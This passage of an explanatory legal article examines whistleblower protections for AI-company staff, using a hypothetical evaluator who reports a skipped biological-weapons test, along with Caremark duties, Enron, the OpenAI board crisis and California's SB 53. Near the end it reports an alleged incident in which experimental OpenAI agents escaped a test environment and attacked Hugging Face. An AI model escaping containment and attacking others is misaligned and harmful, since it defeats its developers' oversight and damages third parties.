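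Shareholders who bring these suits, known as Caremark claims, must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. Showing that the directors were careless or made a poor decision is not enough.

A written warning can supply that knowledge. If the model later helped someone cause a disaster, the evaluator's email would show that the chief executive knew about the missing test five days before the launch. Her email also cites the framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. That makes it stronger evidence than an email that only called the launch reckless, because Delaware judges have been much more willing to fault directors for ignoring breaches of law than for taking business risks that went badly.

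Until 2023 it was unclear whether executives who did not sit on the board owed the same duty. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers do owe a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area, and that it includes reporting red flags upward. A general counsel's area includes legal compliance and a chief executive's covers the whole company, so neither recipient of the evaluator's warning could easily reply that the missing test was outside their responsibility. Five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had acted on the problem once they knew about it.

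Most of these suits fail, usually before shareholders can question any witnesses. Allen called the theory possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on. The exceptions tend to involve deaths and a board that never heard about safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, a privately held ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to tell it about contamination. In 2021 a judge let Boeing shareholders sue over the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had complained internally about safety, but the company had no regular way for such complaints to reach the board. The suit settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims or the employees who had complained.

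A board can therefore protect itself fairly easily. If the directors of the evaluator's company read her email, asked the head of safety about it and recorded why they let the launch proceed, a court would almost certainly not hold them liable, even if their decision was wrong. Careful lawyers know this, so a written warning that mentions a statute has a good chance of reaching the board.

Putting the email in the board's papers also helps. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and materials prepared for directors. An email that stayed with the chief executive would now be harder for them to find.

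A Department of Justice programme gives companies another reason to act quickly. According to Debevoise, a company that reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal complaint can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. The programme covers crimes, so a missing test alone would not qualify, but lying to investors about the test might.

### How Enron reviewed Sherron Watkins's memo

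A company can take a warning seriously enough to hire lawyers and still fail to examine it properly. Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Sherron Watkins, a vice president, had worked for him and had seen some of the figures. In August 2001, the day after the chief executive resigned, she sent an unsigned letter to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and new chief executive. She feared that the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". A week later she met Lay and gave him a longer memo under her own name.

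Watkins had asked Enron not to use Vinson & Elkins, its usual law firm, because the firm had worked on some of the deals. Lay passed the matter to the general counsel, and Enron hired Vinson & Elkins anyway. The company and the firm agreed that the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or analyse each transaction in detail. The lawyers read documents and interviewed executives and two Andersen auditors, most of whom had reason to defend the deals. In mid-October the firm reported that the partnerships looked bad but that the facts did not justify a wider, independent investigation. Enron announced a loss of $618 million the next day and was bankrupt by early December.

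Enron had some reason to use its regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which knew the business and could start at once. That speed would matter to anyone with five days until a launch. But Watkins's complaint was about the accounting, and Enron had told the firm to leave the accounting alone. A committee of Enron's board later criticised the review for showing too little scepticism, while the firm defended it as the limited preliminary inquiry the client had requested. Both can be true, because a review can stay within the client's limits and still miss the substance of the complaint. Similarly, if lawyers asked only whether the right committee had approved the evaluator's launch, they could answer yes without finding out whether anyone had run the test.

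The firm was also advising Enron about Watkins. Two days after she met Lay, one of the firm's lawyers answered Enron's question about the risks of dismissing an employee who had made such a report. The lawyer noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron moved Watkins to another job but did not dismiss her. In 2002 Congress banned listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud.

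### Concerns about the chief executive at OpenAI

Lay could easily find someone to give the memo to. But when a complaint is about the chief executive, the executives who would normally handle it all work for that person, so only the board can decide what to do.

A board that relies on executives for information may not hear of a problem, as OpenAI's directors found before they removed Sam Altman. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the required approval from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, nobody told OpenAI's directors until an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway. The board had just met for six hours, and neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had brought it up. When a former employee made the test public in 2024, Microsoft denied it,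 then withdrew the denial (Senator Warren's office, 2024). Microsoft said that its tests were small and that the safety board had approved them later.

The test seems to have done no harm. But the directors could not have asked about a missed approval they had never heard of. They found out only because an employee happened to meet one of them, not through either company's formal procedures.

In autumn 2023 a six-member non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the organisation's mission, not to shareholders. That autumn Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors (those who did not work for the company) a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had also criticised Altman's management directly to him and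 discussed it with directors. Murati has denied trying to have him removed.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Murati interim chief executive. It gave no examples. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Sutskever, lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it had told almost nobody its reasons and could not run the company without its staff.

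Two of the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review but kept the full report private. According to the summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to reply.

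WilmerHale was more independent than Enron's lawyers had been, since it had not worked on the events under review. Its clients were less independent because they had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Outsiders also cannot check the summary against the report. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that spring that Altman had misled the board for years, including about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman responded by citing the review. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive over many things besides safety and still be left without a good way to oversee safety.

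Testimony in a lawsuit has since shown how the complaint reached the board. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the memo to the independent directors and kept it from Altman, who he feared would make the problems disappear. He also acknowledged relying on Murati's screenshots and not checking several of the claims with the people they concerned. Going around Altman was understandable, but it left the directors with one side of the story, much of it second-hand, and WilmerHale criticised them for not hearing the other. The evaluator's complaint is easier to check, because anyone with access can look for the test result.

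At the trial in spring 2026, Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, and Sutskever testified that he had doubted Altman for about a year before the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever said in his deposition that other directors had favoured a merger with Anthropic during the crisis and that Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly denied this, the Marketing AI Institute reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, O'Brien reported, and the judge dismissed the case without ruling on whether Sutskever's complaints about Altman were true.

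## When general US law protects an internal warning

Lawyers and directors owe their duties to the company, so an employee who loses her job over a warning needs a law that protects employees. The four general statutes that matter most to the evaluator are the federal Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which deal with financial fraud, and California and New York laws that protect reports of almost any lawbreaking. Employees who complain together may also have a claim under the National Labor Relations Act.

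| Statute | Who can claim | What the report must be about | Does a purely internal report count? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and some contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, SEC rules, or fraud against shareholders | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank | Anyone who has reported to the SEC | Securities law | No | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
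| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Any statute, rule or regulation | Yes | Lost pay and other damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Any law, rule or regulation, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
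| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Yes, if employees act together | Reinstatement, back pay |

### The evaluator's email in California

Section 1102.5 gives the evaluator her best protection. It covers reports to a person with authority over the employee or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The chief executive and the general counsel qualify.

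It is less clear whether the subject of the evaluator's warning qualifies, because the section covers breaches of law, not of company policy. Since SB 53 obliges her company to follow its own framework, she can argue that she reported a breach of a state statute. Her email doesn't mention SB 53, but that doesn't necessarily defeat her claim. In 2019 a California appeal court let a county prosecutor sue although he had never told his superiors that he thought they were breaking a particular law. The evaluator would still have to show that she believed at the time that her company was breaking the law, and a sentence in the email saying so would be the easiest proof.

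The company might also argue that she wrote too early. Section 1102.5 refers to information that discloses a violation, and five days before the launch the company hasn't released anything. She could reply that deciding to launch without the test already violated the framework, but a court might not agree. The section separately protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law. If her manager had asked her to sign the release papers and she had refused, the timing would matter much less.

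Arguing that the chief executive already knew about the missing test would not help the company. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, in the case of a nightclub owner who dismissed a worker and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities after she complained to him about unpaid wages. The court held that telling an employer about a violation counts as disclosure even if the employer already knows of it.

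In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to California's AI working group, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that protecting only reports that a company had broken its own policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53, which ties protection to the framework, reduces this problem by requiring large developers to have one, but they still decide how specific to make it.

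### If she worked in New York

New York's section 740 would protect the same email, as well as some warnings that California's general law does not. It covers an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the practice breaks any law. If the model had narrowly passed its test but the evaluator still thought it could help someone make a biological weapon, California's section 1102.5 would probably not protect her. She would have a reasonable argument under section 740 if she explained what the model could do and who might be harmed.

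The New York statute was much weaker until January 2022. It required an actual violation of law that also endangered public health or safety, which excluded most financial misconduct. Joseph Sullivan, a hedge-fund compliance officer, alleged that he had confronted his superior about illegal trading. He lost in New York's highest court in 2012, but that allegation would probably give him a claim under the present wording.

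### If the company were listed

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, protects reports to a supervisor or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The evaluator's email went to the right people, but she would probably have no claim even if her employer were publicly listed, because she reported a missing biological test, which is a safety problem, and said nothing about fraud.

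Suppose she added that the company had told investors it ran this test before every release. She would then be reporting that the company had made a false statement to shareholders, which is the kind of report Congress wrote the section to protect. She wouldn't have to prove fraud, only that she reasonably believed it had happened. Her case would be stronger if the statement appeared in a prospectus or annual report and was important enough to affect how investors valued the shares. It would be much weaker if the statement was a stray remark by an executive on a podcast.

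In 2013 a federal appeals court in Denver held that section 806 covers reports of mail and wire fraud even when the fraud isn't aimed at shareholders. An evaluator at a listed company might therefore be protected if she reported that its sales staff were knowingly telling customers that the model had passed a test nobody had run.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees alleged that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. The complaint was unresolved when the paper was written. The paper points out that, on this theory, staff at a company that made no safety commitments would have nothing to report, however dangerous its models were.

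The extra sentence would also help the evaluator at her actual employer, which is private. Federal law forbids fraud in private share sales too, so in California she would be reporting a second breach of law. That could help her if the company persuaded a court that the framework did not require the test.

### Which developers Sarbanes-Oxley covers

Section 806 covers companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, as well as subsidiaries whose results appear in such a company's consolidated accounts. By December 2026 it covered Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI through their listed parents, and Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News. It still did not cover OpenAI. When OpenAI submitted its confidential papers in June, it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", O'Brien reported.

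A 2009 guide from The Employment Law Group explains that section 806 applies only if the company's registration is in effect when it retaliates, which makes the section narrower than other parts of the act. Filing to list is therefore not enough. In one case an employee had no claim because the employer acted two weeks before it became subject to the registration rules. Anthropic filed its public registration statement on 26 October, so an employee it dismissed at the end of that month would have fallen outside the section. An employee who raised a concern in October and was dismissed in December would probably be covered, because coverage depends on the date of the dismissal.

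Judges have generally refused to apply section 806 to people employed entirely abroad. In 2008, one rejected a claim from a worker in Goldman Sachs's London office. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its researchers would have to rely mainly on British law.

The evaluator might argue that section 806 covers her because her private employer has listed customers. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the section can protect employees of a private contractor that works for a listed company. The case involved mutual funds, which had almost no employees of their own and hired private firms to run them. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* records an earlier judge's worry that a broad reading would cover every private company that has any contract with a listed one. Lower courts have since read the 2014 decision narrowly, so the section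 would probably not cover the evaluator just because her employer sells a chatbot to a listed bank.

A listed company's audit committee must also have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting and auditing. A missing capability test is not an accounting or auditing matter, so an evaluator would have to report it through whatever channel the company offers for safety concerns.

### Why Dodd-Frank doesn't protect the email

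Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010 to reward and protect people who help the SEC. It also protects employees of unlisted companies and offers double back pay, so for a while employees who had reported only to their managers tried to use it.

Fox Rothschild's *Justices Say Dodd-Frank's Whistleblower Protections Cover Only Those Who Report to SEC* recounts that Digital Realty dismissed Paul Somers after he reported possible securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", and in 2018 all nine Supreme Court justices held that Somers did not fit the definition.

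Dodd-Frank therefore doesn't protect the evaluator for sending her email, whoever employs her and whatever she writes about investors. It would protect her only if she told the SEC about a possible securities violation before the company retaliated. The Supreme Court noted that an employee who reports to both the SEC and a manager can be protected even if the employer punishes her only for the internal report. But another law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, has to protect the internal report, so this would help an Anthropic employee more than an OpenAI employee.

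### Complaints made together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, including those without a union. The evaluator wrote alone and about a danger to the public, so the Act probably doesn't protect her. If she and four colleagues had complained that managers were making them work through the night to finish tests before a launch, they would have a good claim.

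A group letter about the danger itself would be riskier. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because it found that their concern was for the residents and not for their own working conditions. AI researchers who jointly object to a release could lose for the same reason, unless they also explained how the decision affected their work.

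The act excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority over others, such as the power to hire, discipline or direct them. A senior evaluator who only gives technical advice may still count as an employee, but the head of her team probably would not. The act is therefore less likely to cover people senior enough to be present when executives decide on a launch.

### How an employee proves retaliation

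Employers rarely put in writing that they dismissed someone for complaining, so section 806 and section 1102.5 divide the burden of proof. Under the ordinary civil standard, the employee must show that her protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the action taken against her. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. In California, the employer must show that this is highly probable.

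*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2022, shows why the division of the burden of proof matters. Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through a chain of hardware stores. He alleged that his manager had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back. He reported this to the company's ethics line, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his claim under an older test that required him to show that PPG's explanation was a pretext. The California court unanimously held that this was the wrong test for section 1102.5. An employee can win even if the employer's stated reason is genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the firing and the employer cannot show that it would have fired him anyway.

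The evaluator's employer may have a genuine reason for dismissing her, such as late work or difficult behavior in meetings. Under the older test, that reason could have ended her claim. Under *Lawson*, her claim then depends on whether the company would have dismissed her for that reason alone.

The leading federal case concerns Trevor Murray, a bond strategist at the Swiss bank UBS. Murray told his manager that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his research. UBS dismissed him in 2012 and said it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but a federal appeals court in New York set the verdict aside because the judge had not required proof that UBS meant to retaliate. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It said an employer can break the law without ill will, for example by moving an employee to a job without SEC reporting duties because it thinks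 he would be happier there. That would matter to an evaluator whose chief executive, meaning well, moved her to a team that never saw launch decisions.

Murray still lost his award when the case returned to the appeals court, which set the verdict aside again in February 2025 by two votes to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Judge Michael Park wrote that such a factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Murray lost the $903,300 verdict and an award of about $1.77 million for legal fees. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

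UBS called the dispute over wording "pure semantics". Murray's lawyers replied in a U.S. Supreme Court filing (2025) that an appeals court would hardly throw out a jury's verdict over semantics, which seems right. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), they also argued that the ruling made the New York court an outlier and stopped employees from relying on evidence such as close timing. The federal appeals court that covers California has used the broader wording in cases brought by railway workers, so an evaluator at a listed developer might have a better chance with the same federal claim in San Francisco than in New York.

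Section 740 of New York's labor law gives an employer a defence if it acted on grounds other than the employee's report, and does not require the employer to prove those grounds by clear and convincing evidence. New York protects warnings about more kinds of danger than California does, but an evaluator dismissed in New York would find it harder to win her case.

### The 90-day presumption and a worked example

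Since January 2024, a California statute known as SB 497 has created a presumption in favour of an employee's retaliation claim if the employer acts against her within 90 days of a protected report. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also forbids retaliation for conduct that section 1102.5 protects. Debevoise tells companies to expect claims under both sections from people dismissed after raising AI risks. An employer can rebut the presumption, but the statute does not specify how much evidence is needed.

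Suppose the evaluator sends her email on 5 March 2026 and the model ships on 10 March. On 26 March she gets her first poor review at the company. On 6 May the company tells her that it is merging two evaluation teams and that her last day will be 29 May.

The company acted 62 days after her email, so she benefits from the presumption. She would still want evidence that the email contributed to the decision. The timing and the contrast with her earlier reviews help, but a message from the head of safety complaining that she had gone over everyone's heads would help much more.

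The company would then have to show that it would have cut her job anyway. A January budget that already listed her post for closure would be strong evidence, because nobody could have written it in response to the email. A list drawn up in April would be much weaker, especially if the company kept colleagues who had worse reviews and had raised no concerns.

If the company had waited until 10 June, 97 days after the email, she would have lost the presumption but not her claim. An employer that knows the rule could wait until the 90 days have passed, but a sudden run of critical notes about a previously well-regarded employee, ending just after day 90, might persuade a jury more than the presumption would have.

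The deadlines also start at this point. If the company were listed and her email had accused it of misleading investors, she would have 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Department of Labor. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2021) explains that the 180 days run from when an employee receives "final, definitive, and unequivocal notice" of the dismissal, not from the last day at work. Her deadline would therefore be Monday 2 November. If she counted from her last day, 29 May, she would think she had until 25 November and could file too late.

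State law allows more time. In California she could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within a year or sue under section 1102.5 within three. In New York she could sue under section 740 within two years. She would have six months to file a charge with the board under the federal National Labor Relations Act.

### When raising concerns is the job

The evaluator's employer could argue that her email was "duty speech", meaning that writing it was part of her job. Courts have accepted versions of this argument in other settings. In 2006, for example, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

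The argument that a report is unprotected because making it was part of the employee's job should fail under the statutes that matter most here. The California and New York statutes expressly allow protection whether or not reporting is part of the job. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't address the question directly, but the Department of Labor's review board held in 2010 that section 806 protects reports made as part of ordinary duties. Any other reading would exclude the auditors and compliance officers who are most likely to discover a fraud.

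The evaluator would still have difficulty proving that she was dismissed because of her warning. If she has reported forty missing or failed tests in two years and her managers thanked her for most of them, the company can ask why it would have dismissed her for the forty-first. Her best answer is to show how that report differed from the others. She wrote to the chief executive instead of her manager, asked for a delay to a launch, and said that the company was breaking its own published rules. A subject line marking the message as a formal report would make the difference clearer later. Without one, the executives might honestly say that they took it for another routine update.

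Congress has set an extra requirement for federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. When they claim retaliation for a disclosure made in the normal course of that job, they must show that the agency acted in reprisal. Neither California nor New York requires this of an evaluator.

### Arbitration and delay

Many American employers require new staff to agree to settle any dispute through a private arbitrator instead of a court. Congress made these agreements unenforceable for section 806 claims, but state claims have no such exemption. California tried to stop employers from requiring arbitration, but in 2023 a federal appeals court held that federal law overrode the attempt. If the evaluator signed an arbitration agreement, she would probably have to take her section 1102.5 claim to an arbitrator. The Labor Commissioner, who is not a party to the agreement,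 could still investigate.

Arbitration is often quicker than a lawsuit, which may suit someone who needs a new job. It also means no jury and usually no public record, so other employees might never learn that the company dismissed an evaluator over a missing test, or that an arbitrator found it liable.

An employee with claims under both state and federal law might end up pursuing them in two places. She must first file a Sarbanes-Oxley claim with the Department of Labor, but if the department has made no final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The department can order her employer to reinstate her while the case continues, though at least one federal appeals court has declined to enforce such an order.

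The right to move to court is valuable because the department can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who raised safety concerns at Boeing and complained of retaliation under the aviation whistleblower law, which did not give him that right. The department's investigation took nearly four years. Another three years passed before lawyers took his testimony, and he died before anyone had decided his case.

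Courts can be slow too. Lawson sued PPG in 2018, but the courts didn't establish which test applied to him until 2022. When Claims Journal published *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025), Murray was facing another trial, eight years after his first and almost fourteen years after UBS dismissed him.

The evaluator would have much less time. Workers on an H-1B, the usual visa for engineers sponsored by their employer, generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. If her last day were 29 May, that period would end on 28 July, more than three months before even the deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

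## Whistleblower laws written for AI, in the United States and Europe

The general statutes help the evaluator most when her company has broken a rule. Since 2025, legislators have tried to also protect at least some people at AI companies who warn of dangers even when no rule has been broken. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, several bills are pending in Congress, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act. Britain has no AI statute, but a 1998 employment law would fit the evaluator's situation fairly well.

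| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Reply owed to the person reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Only a catastrophic risk, and only for safety staff | Monthly updates at the largest developers |
| New York and Illinois general laws | In force | Yes, if substantial and specific | None |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed as a separate bill | Yes, if substantial and specific | None |
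| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | In force for AI Act breaches since August | Generally not | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback in 3 months |
| Britain, Public Interest Disclosure Act | In force | Yes, if anyone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | None |

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The main protection in California's SB 53 applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it leads to injury or loss of property. Almost any reading of the definition would include an evaluator who tests whether models can help make biological weapons.

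It is less clear whether the definition covers other jobs. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights. A court could therefore interpret the definition to cover a large share of a company's staff, or only the safety team. The definition does not cover contractors.

A covered employee can report two things. One is that the developer has broken SB 53's own rules, for example by ignoring its safety framework. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no rule has been broken. To be catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material and meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type:

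- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model with no meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- a model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, still protects staff who are not covered employees if they report a breach of SB 53. It would protect an engineer who builds the chat window for reporting the missing test as a breach, but not for saying that a lawful release was too dangerous.

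The act protects covered employees who report a danger or a breach, whether or not anyone has been hurt, though some critics have read it more narrowly. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argued that, short of a predicted catastrophe, employees are protected only once someone has been hurt. That reading confuses what employees may report with which employees are covered. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the term only determines who is covered. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he thought it protected reports made "before or after" harm.

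The list of incidents is a more serious limit. In an earlier article, LawAI imagined tests showing that a model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Conventional explosives are still not on the list, so an employee who warned of this would have no protection under the danger provision, however many people might die. Cyberattacks directed by a human are also not on the list. The act also would not cover a model that might contribute to hundreds of deaths one at a time, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

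### The evaluator's email under SB 53

The evaluator knows that a test result is missing but not what the test would have shown, so she has only weak evidence of a specific danger. She would have a better argument if the company's previous model had come close to the framework's limit and the new one was plainly more capable. The act excludes information that anyone could get in similar form elsewhere, so the company could reply that the new model only repeats published textbooks. It is therefore easier for her to report a breach of the framework than a specific danger, as long as the framework clearly requires the test.

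The danger provision solves one of her problems. The company could argue that she reported a breach too early, before it had released anything, but a danger only has to exist when she reports it. It would help her to mention both the breach and the danger in the email, with a sentence on what the model might help someone do.

It also matters that she wrote to two people. SB 53 protects an internal report to someone with authority over the employee, or to another *covered employee* who can investigate or correct the problem. The chief executive has authority over her, but the general counsel probably doesn't supervise her and may not count as a covered employee. Section 1102.5 would protect a report to the general counsel about a breach of law, because it covers reports to any employee with the power to investigate. But if the test had been run and she was objecting to a narrow pass rather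 than a breach of law, an email to the general counsel alone might have left her without protection.

Outside the company, she could report to the California Attorney General or a "federal authority". The act doesn't define that phrase, and LawAI doubts that the term covers members of Congress. The act doesn't mention journalists.

### The anonymous channel

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

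The quarterly report may be the most useful part, because it makes it much harder for executives to keep a warning from directors, who risk personal liability if they consciously ignore one. The monthly update is more modest, but it goes further than OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for replying to people who raise safety concerns.

The evaluator gets neither benefit from her email, because she sent it under her own name to two executives instead of using the channel. She could fix this by submitting the same text through the channel that afternoon. But if she did so on 5 March, her first update would be due in early April, almost four weeks after the launch, and the directors might not see the report until June. The Legislature designed the channel to make a company answer for how it handles a report, and did not give anyone a way to stop a release.

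Anonymity may not last long either. Only a handful of people would know that a particular test was missing, and LawAI notes that the act doesn't forbid a company from working out who wrote a report. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. A sincere but careless employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under the act.

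The Legislature also does not explain what makes a channel "reasonable". A company might put its legal department in charge, or an executive whose decisions employees usually complain about. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending an equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending all covered employees a written notice each year that they must acknowledge.

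### Remedies, and the first year of SB 53

SB 53 divides the burden of proof as section 1102.5 does. An employee can ask a judge for an order protecting her while the case continues, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak, and cannot suspend the order during an appeal. California's general law already allowed similar orders.

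For someone on a sponsored visa, a court order keeping her in her job could matter more than damages. If a judge kept the evaluator in her job in late May, the 60-day period for leaving the country would not begin. But the order would not require the company to recall the model, and the company could still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

LawAI considers the state's $10,000 fine for retaliation far too low for companies of this size, especially next to the $1 million maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. The fine is trivial for them, though paying an engineer's lost earnings could cost a company many times as much. A more basic weakness is that the Attorney General has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law, so the state could protect the evaluator for reporting a narrow pass but be unable to do anything about it.

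The statute behind the Attorney General's hotline requires confidentiality during the first review of a call, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. LawAI also objects that reports to the state carry no guarantee of confidentiality, which is too strong given these protections. The Attorney General may still share employees' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security.

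Few developers publish how much computing power they use, so it was initially unclear how many companies the act covered. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Anthropic has since set up compliance frameworks for the act.

No whistleblower claim under SB 53 appears to have become public in 2026. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed, so outsiders may then learn whether anyone has used the law.

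California's largest action against an AI developer so far relies on older law. The state sued OpenAI under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026. It alleged that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleged that OpenAI had broken its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The Attorney General had already served a subpoena on OpenAI and was also monitoring the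 wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned in June that the test environment was unsafe and that the agents might attack another company. SB 53 lists models escaping control, but to rely on its danger provision, the employee would have needed reason to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An accurate prediction of the incident, as the state alleges it, would probably have fallen short of that threshold. The employee would have been safer pointing to a breach of the company's framework or a misleading public statement about it.

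### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states' laws take effect at the start of 2027, but neither state relies on its AI law to protect whistleblowers.

San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law, section 740. The evaluator would be better off under section 740 because it sets no minimum number of deaths, though she would lose the anonymous channel and the monthly updates. The RAISE Act would still help her indirectly. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so an employee who reported a failure to do so would be reporting a breach of state law.

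Illinois's SB 315 will similarly create duties whose breach employees can report. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which might catch a skipped test that nobody reported. Illinois workers also have a strong general whistleblower statute. According to LawAI, it covers any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Since 2025 it has expressly covered reports made to supervisors, officers and board members. If the evaluator worked in Chicago, she would have a good claim whether the company had skipped the test or narrowly passed it.

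### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

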